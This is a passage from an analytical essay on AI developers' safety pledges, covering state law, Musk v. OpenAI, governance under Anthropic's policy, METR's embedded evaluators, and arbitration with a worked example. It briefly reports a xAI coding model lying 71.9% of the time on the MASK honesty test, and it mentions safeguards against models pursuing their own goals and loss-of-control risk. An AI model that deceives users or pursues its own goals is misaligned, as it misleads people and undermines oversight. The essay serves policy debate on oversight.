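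The American state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

### The first accusations

The best-known accusation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI rated it "High" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Gallagher writes for, says this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way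 to measure.

Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. If a judge found it unclear, the type of case would matter. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, but a company facing a penalty can hope the court will read the term in its favor.

Even a numerical threshold does not always prevent such arguments. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, and California's Attorney General does not appear to have sued any developer under the law since.

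### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came closest to a ruling on whether an AI developer had abandoned its founding promise. He gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, when it was purely a nonprofit, and sued in 2024 over its move to a structure with a profit-making arm. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would legally oblige OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. The usual obstacle to enforcing a pledge as a contract is that nothing was given in exchange for it, but a trust doesn't require an exchange.

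In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But at a January 2026 hearing she saw "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about the nonprofit structure, as New India Abroad reported, and she sent the case to trial.

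If a charity's original purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, a court can direct its money to a similar purpose, but the trustees can't make that decision on their own. OpenAI did not ask a court to do this. Its lawyers argued that its mission had never changed, that Musk's donations came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a profit-making entity to compete with Google, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

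The court never had to choose between these accounts. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known enough by 2021. Musk said he would appeal.

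Gradual change made it hard for the builders in *Davis Contractors* to say when their contract had ended, and it hurt Musk when he tried to enforce the promise in his case. Anyone who thinks a developer is drifting away from its pledge may have to sue while the drift still looks small and the damage is hardest to prove.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained more than Musk did. Before letting OpenAI restructure in October 2025, they secured conditions, including that a safety committee of its nonprofit could halt a model's release. They could bargain for these conditions because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plans, and they had the power to go to court if the company broke its promise.

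## Who should judge whether circumstances have changed enough?

Courts seldom rule on safety pledges, so a developer that says changed circumstances have released it from one usually judges its own claim. The developer has a conflict of interest, since it can sell more without the pledge, and it holds most of the evidence. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

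In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its threshold for automated research included a doubling of the pace of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

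### The case for letting developers judge themselves

Developers can reply that outsiders know too little and take too long. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic. Even with the company's data, METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it, and so were Anthropic's own researchers.

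The judge would need to rule quickly because the leading American developers are only a few months apart. A ruling that took six months might come after a three-month lead had disappeared. In June 2026, Amodei similarly worried that governments' early policy measures were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

These are good reasons to give an outside judge access and a deadline, but weaker reasons to have no outside judge. Outsiders lack access mainly when developers withhold it, and METR learned a great deal once Anthropic gave it access. A developer knows its own models better than anyone, but it has the least advantage over an outside judge when it blames competition, as Anthropic did, because it can't see inside its rivals either.

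Amodei himself doesn't think developers should make the final decision. Mowshowitz quotes him writing in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Who decides now

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can object but can't veto a change. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, so the same person can propose a new rule and decide what the old one allows.

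Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust's trustees had no financial stake in the company and would choose some of its directors. That makes the Trust the most independent of the bodies involved. It has more say over outside review than over the policy itself. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The Trust must also approve decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk, but the board would only have to consult the Trust to remove that power.

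In a full external review, Anthropic sends the Risk Report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers see almost everything and can criticise the company's redactions. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate, and they don't have to wait for the comments. Anthropic says it will try to get reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

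The annual outside review covers only procedure. A firm examining the February 2026 rewrite could have confirmed that the board had voted and consulted the Trust, but it would not have asked whether competition justified dropping the pause.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep these decisions in-house. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Changes to the framework go through the same process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety committee that can halt a release, but the committee is also part of the organisation that made the pledge. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assigned internal councils to review its response when a model reached a warning threshold.

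### Employees and paid reviewers

Employees have good access to information and can act quickly. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them and lets staff report violations anonymously. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. But their careers depend on the company, and those who own shares may gain if it drops a pledge, so employees are better suited to provide evidence than to decide whether circumstances have changed enough.

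A paid reviewer has less to lose by disagreeing if the developer can't hire a more agreeable one next time. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested the effect of such incentives on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected then polluted less.

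Anthropic excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and teams whose success depends entirely on working with companies like it. But CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them. A shared fund and a reviewer chosen by someone else would address that concern better than excluding certain reviewers.

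Karnofsky warns that few organisations are both expert and independent enough for this work, and for now he seems to be right. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and calls its own reviews an experiment. Karnofsky also worries about a useless pause. To help avoid one, the developer could let the reviewer consider whether a pause would still protect people, as well as whether a model had crossed a threshold.

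### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that their job would include checking that a company kept its safety commitments. Six METR employees had joined Anthropic by mid-October. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the architecture of Anthropic's models.

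Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This is much better than the arrangement for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes a review.

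Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change course, whereas METR can only publish its objections. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He may be right about a full audit, but six people could probably check one claim about one safeguard.

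METR's separate review of Anthropic's research speed gives some idea of how long a broad investigation takes. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

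METR published its conclusions 12 weeks after it started, with most of the key evidence redacted. Infobae reports that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. A ruling on changed circumstances that took as long would use up nearly all of a three-month lead.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

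Auditors could compare several rivals by the same standard, which nobody inside a single company can do. But an auditor of internal controls would mainly check whether a company followed its own rules, much as Anthropic's annual reviewer does. The accord is also voluntary, so a signatory could withdraw if it expected an unfavourable finding. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

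### An agency that can say no

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a stronger judge in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asking for government to have the power to "block or deter" a release that carries a serious danger of catastrophe. OpenAI had published a proposal eight days earlier that would not let an evaluator block deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

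Amodei's November proposal would go further and let government block training as well as deployment. WPXI reports that it would also require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Under such a law, a developer could not escape the duty to pause by rewriting its own policy.

An agency could also demand evidence from every developer in its jurisdiction. But officials might use this power to punish companies they dislike, and the reported threat to Anthropic's Pentagon contract suggests that this danger is real. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the others), with safeguards against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous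 AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. That is a reason for the agency to write the thresholds itself, without relying on any one company's draft.

Some critics think even this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Congress may become more receptive to regulation when Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but the White House could resist. Until a law passes, a developer that wants a judge with binding power has to appoint one by contract.

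### An agreed arbitrator

A developer could agree in advance to obey an arbitrator's decision. Such decisions can be quick. In Britain, the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 lets either side of most construction contracts take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both sides must follow the decision unless a court or arbitrator later overturns it or they settle the dispute themselves, so a builder can get paid without waiting for a trial.

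In a construction dispute, each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. When a developer asks to leave a pledge to the public, no opposing party is automatically there to do this. To create one, the developer would have to sign its contract with a trustee who represented the people at risk, and set aside money for the trustee to hire experts. The developer should not be able to dismiss the trustee or the arbitrator during a case.

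### Burden of proof, notice and reasons

The developer should bear the burden of proof, because it wants the change and holds most of the evidence. The judge should require more certainty when wrongly releasing the developer would do more harm than wrongly holding it to its pledge. Let *W* be the harm of wrongly releasing it and *H* the harm of wrongly holding it. If the judge gives the developer's claim a probability *p* of being true, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* from releasing it and *p* × *H* from refusing. Releasing it is better only if *p* is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *H*).

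If a wrongful release would do nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the judge should be at least 90% sure that release is justified. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, anything above 50% is enough. A pause does more harm the longer it lasts, so the required probability should fall with time. This gives a developer some protection against waiting forever for perfect evidence.

The pledge should stay in force while the judge considers the claim. Otherwise the developer could finish training the model before anyone ruled on whether it was allowed to. A deadline limits how long the developer has to wait, but the pledge should not lapse when the deadline passes, because the developer could then win by withholding documents. The deadline should start running only once the judge has the evidence it asked for. If the judge is at fault for a delay, a substitute should take over.

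The developer should publish its claim that circumstances have changed when it makes it. Anthropic may now publish a new policy on the day it takes effect, which leaves nobody time to challenge the reasons. Thirty days' notice would give employees and rivals a chance to correct mistakes. The judge should also publish its reasons, and should have the same right to criticise redactions that METR already has at Anthropic.

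### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer has promised to pause if its safeguards against biological weapons fall behind, with an exception if a rival has, or is about to have, a model past the same threshold without comparable safeguards. The developer's safeguards have now fallen behind, and it wants to use the exception. A supplier has told it that a rival is finishing a very large training run, and one of the rival's former employees says the rival's safeguards aren't ready. The case and its probabilities are invented.

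The developer can't confirm this by looking at the rival's released products. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October 2026 Anthropic itself finished training three models that it had not released by early November. The table shows what each judge could find out. The times are rough guesses, except for the 30 days, which is Anthropic's timetable for external reviewers, and the 28 days, which comes from construction disputes.

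| Judge | What it could verify | Likely time | Effect of its finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's board | The developer's own safeguards, but only rumours about the rival | Days | Releases the developer |
| Employees | Much the same | Days to weeks | They can object internally or in public |
| Paid reviewer | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claim | 30 days | Public criticism |
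| Embedded evaluators | The developer's tests and safeguards; the rival's only if evaluators work there too | 2 to 12 weeks | Public criticism |
| Accord auditor | Each signatory's internal controls | Months | Public pressure |
| Licensing agency | Both companies' models and safeguards, if both are in its jurisdiction | Weeks to months | Can block either company |
| Arbitrator | What the developer submits and the rival volunteers | 28 days | Binds the developer by contract |

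Suppose the developer has agreed to an arbitrator who must be at least 90% sure, and both companies have embedded evaluators. (OpenAI has promised an arrangement similar to Anthropic's.) The case might go as follows:

- **Day 0.** The developer publishes its claim and gives its evidence to the arbitrator. It keeps pausing, and a trustee argues against the claim.
- **Day 7.** The arbitrator thinks there is a 95% chance that the rival's model will pass the threshold, given the size of the training run. She puts the chance that it lacks comparable safeguards at only 70%, because she has just one witness. If these judgements are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%, so the pledge stands.
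- **Day 10.** She asks the rival to let its evaluators answer one question, which is whether it has comparable safeguards. The rival agrees.
- **Day 24.** The evaluators report that it doesn't. The arbitrator raises the 70% to 98%, and the overall probability rises to 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%.
- **Day 28.** She suspends the pause and publishes her reasons. The developer must keep its existing safeguards, and must pause again if the rival installs comparable ones.

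A rival with good safeguards has a strong reason to cooperate on day 10, because proving they are good keeps a competitor paused. If the rival refuses, the arbitrator can treat the refusal as some evidence that its safeguards are weak, but not as proof, since it may only be protecting trade secrets.

Getting the answer would still be difficult. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team works under binding agreements, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. Both companies would have to agree beforehand to let their evaluators give the arbitrator a yes or no. They might also need government help, since Amodei says some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally challenging.

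Without the rival's answer, the probability would remain at 66.5% and the developer would stay paused, though it could apply again later. Under the formula, 66.5% would be enough to end the pause if wrongly continuing it did at least about half as much harm as wrongly ending it.

If the judge were a licensing agency instead, it could use the same evidence to stop the rival from releasing its model. That would remove the developer's reason for resuming and protect the public from both models.
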